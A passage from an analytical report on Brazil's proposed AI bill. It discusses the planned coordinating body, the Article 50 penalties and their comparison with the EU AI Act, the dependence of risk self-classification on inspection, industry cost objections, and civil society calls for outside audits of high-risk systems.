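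The government has proposed a companion bill to create the SIA. Under a clause reproduced in IAB (2026), from the institute of Brazilian lawyers, a body advising the president would approve strategic guidelines for the ANPD and sector agencies to implement. The body could also require them to consider updating the high-risk list. This would improve coordination but also give the government of the day more influence over technical regulators.

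### Penalties

Article 50 of the 2024 text provides for warnings, fines, publication of the offence, exclusion from regulatory sandboxes for up to five years, and bans on processing particular databases. Regulators can also suspend a system's development, supply or operation, in whole or in part, temporarily or permanently. They can act before a case ends if they fear harm that would be hard to repair.

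Fines can reach R$50 million (about US$9 million) per infringement or, for private companies, 2% of the group's gross revenue in Brazil in its last financial year, excluding taxes. The clause doesn't make clear which limit prevails. For a group with revenue of R$10 billion, 2% would be R$200 million, four times the fixed limit. Brazil's data protection law uses the same two figures and makes R$50 million the maximum, so a court might well read the AI bill the same way. The EU AI Act allows much higher fines for companies, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for banned uses, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

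Suspension is therefore likely to be the greater threat to a large company. It is also the main threat to the welfare agency, because Article 50 does not allow fines against public bodies. But the same article requires "at minimum" a fine for any excessive-risk system, with no exception for the state. A public authority that ran a banned social scoring scheme would fall under both rules, and Congress should say which one takes precedence.

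### Why self-classification depends on inspection

Gomes presented his text as regulating more after the event and much less in advance, which makes inspection more important. If a company wrongly decides that its system is not high risk, it will probably carry out no impact assessment, send nothing to the regulators and never appear in the public database. Regulators will then have little information about some of the systems they most need to examine.

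The authorities can demand a preliminary assessment, and they can also find such systems through anonymous complaints and joint investigations. The ANPD can audit systems that produce "relevant legal effects" as well as those that are high risk, so a company cannot avoid an audit simply by choosing a lower category. Serious incidents must also be reported, but only after the authorities have set the deadline and defined what counts as serious.

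Fines deter misclassification only if regulators use these powers often enough. Suppose they catch one misclassified system in a hundred and impose a R$50 million fine each time. Misclassifying a system would then cost R$500,000 on average, and a company might save more than that by ignoring the high-risk duties. Article 50 allows lighter penalties for companies that show good faith and have internal risk controls, but this matters only to a company that expects an inspection. Article 74 gives the government two years to provide the ANPD with the resources it needs, so the agency could take on its new responsibilities before it has the capacity to carry them out.

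### Cost, trade secrets and outside scrutiny

Brasil de Fato named the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta among the bill's opponents before the Senate vote. IAB criticized the bill's burden, calling the July 2024 version extremely complex, and preferred general principles and quick enforcement. An article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) warned that a law meant to make business more predictable could make it less predictable.

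The 2024 text goes a long way to reduce companies' costs. Regulators can simplify the impact assessment, and Gomes removed the proposed designated AI officer so that companies could organise their own governance. Small firms and start-ups that help develop the national technology industry get separate criteria, which must take account of how many people their systems affect. This condition matters because a firm with ten employees could supply the system that decides millions of welfare claims.

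Companies also object to being punished twice for the same conduct, for example under the AI law and the data protection law. Gomes rejected amendments to rule this out, but regulators must take earlier final penalties into account. The bill already protects trade secrets in the impact assessment, the public database and audits, so the greater danger now may be that companies publish conclusions too vague to be useful. Senator Mara Gabrilli wanted the health regulator to decide whether assessments of medical systems should be public or available only to health professionals and services.

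Civil society's objection is about who checks the assessors. In *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), Coalizão Direitos na Rede argued that preventing discrimination requires transparency and diversity from a system's conception and design onwards. On that view, an assessment comes too late if a company writes it alone and an auditor may read it years later. Lemos and colleagues argue more narrowly for outside participation, which they consider most relevant to uses with wide social effects, such as facial recognition and content moderation.

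No article of the 2024 text requires an outside audit of a high-risk system before its launch. The ANPD may order audits and give accredited institutions access to data to carry them out, and regulators may accredit bodies to check whether companies comply. Requiring an outside audit for every high-risk system would be expensive and would probably overwhelm the few qualified auditors. The requirement is easier to justify for a welfare system, because claimants cannot take their claim to a competing agency and the state would bear the cost. The jurists' rule would have allowed that distinction, because it let the authority specify when outside assessors were compulsory.
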